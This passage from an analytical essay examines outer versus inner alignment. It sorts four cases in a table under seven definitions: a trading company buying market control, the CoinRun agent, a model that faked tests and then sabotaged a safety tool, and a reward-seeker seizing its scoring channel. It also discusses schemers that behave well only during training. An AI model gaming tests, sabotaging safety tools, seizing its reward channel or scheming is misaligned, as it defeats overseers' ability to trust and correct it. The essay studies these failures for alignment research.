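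In another of Turner's examples, a designer watches through one-way glass as a system solves mazes, and presses a reward button each time it touches a gold coin. The physical reward process isn't safe to maximize, because a convincing fake display behind the glass could also win the reward. If the system comes to care about gold coins, it isn't trying to maximize that process. Outer and inner alignment with the process have then both failed, even though the designer has the intended system.

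Turner argues that so-called inner failures are the only process known to have produced human values. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing the signals of his brain's reward circuitry, although those signals helped to form his loyalty. This shows that such failures can end well, but the evidence comes from only one species, whose brains differ greatly from the networks that developers train. One reader of Turner's essay agreed that rewards shape a network without setting its goal, but took this as a reason for pessimism because it leaves developers with even less control over the result.

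Hubinger has come to partly agree with this view. He has said that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that developers should find an aligned objective and then train a model to optimize it. Turner's objection doesn't eliminate the crossed cases, though, because one can still ask, without the terms "outer" and "inner", which actions training rewarded and what the system went on to do.

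### The crossed cases under seven definitions

The table sorts one case from each of the four kinds discussed earlier:

- a trading company whose training rewards total profit, and which therefore buys control over its market
- the CoinRun agent, which learned from correct rewards to go right and ignore the coin
- Anthropic's model, which learned to fake tests and went on to sabotage a safety tool
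- a reward-seeker that serves its users in training, where every score is accurate, and seizes its scoring channel afterwards

A case is "crossed" when its label conflicts with the behaviour the pairing would predict. The seizure is both proxy-gaming and influence-seeking, so it is at least partly crossed whichever label it has.

| How one sorts the failure | Trading company | CoinRun agent | Sabotage after faked tests | Seized scoring channel |
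|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective is what the designers would have scored | Outer, crossed | Inner, crossed | Inner | Inner, partly crossed |
| Objective is what the physical process registers | Outer, crossed | Inner, crossed | Inner | Outer, partly crossed |
| Feedback, judged by outputs | Outer, crossed | Inner, crossed | Outer, crossed | Inner, partly crossed |
| Feedback, judged by outputs and reasons | Outer, crossed | Outer | Outer, crossed | Outer, partly crossed |
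| Root cause | Outer, crossed | Inner, crossed | No single cause | Neither, for Ngo |
| Optimal policies on the training data (Wentworth's original version) | Outer, crossed | Outer | Outer, crossed | Outer, partly crossed |
| Optimal policies on all data (Hubinger) | Outer, crossed | Inner, crossed | Both, partly crossed | Concept breaks down |
| **Does the crossing survive?** | **Under every definition** | **Vanishes under two** | **Vanishes under two** | **Changes sides** |

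Some of these entries are judgement calls. Sorting by objective makes the sabotage an inner failure, because it earned no test score, but makes the faked tests that led to it an outer failure. Judging the CoinRun agent's reasons requires accepting that a small game-playing network has reasons.

The trading company is the most robust example of influence-seeking that counts as outer misalignment, because the system bought control during training and was rewarded for it. We don't have to guess how the purchase would have been scored, and the system didn't generalize badly to a new situation. The same is true of the language models that El and Zou trained to win votes, at least for the misleading messages that the simulated audience preferred. The trading company example does depend on training over a long horizon. If the system had been trained on single periods, a later purchase of control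 would be an inner failure by the feedback test.

Adopting Wentworth's original definition, or requiring good feedback to take reasons into account, would remove the CoinRun counterexample, but it would also turn the schemer into a case of outer misalignment. The schemer is the pairing's standard example of influence-seeking from inner misalignment, and it made the pairing plausible. A schemer that behaves perfectly throughout training is optimal on the training data, so its failure is outer under Wentworth's definition. It also behaves well for bad reasons, so its failure is outer if good feedback must take reasons into account.
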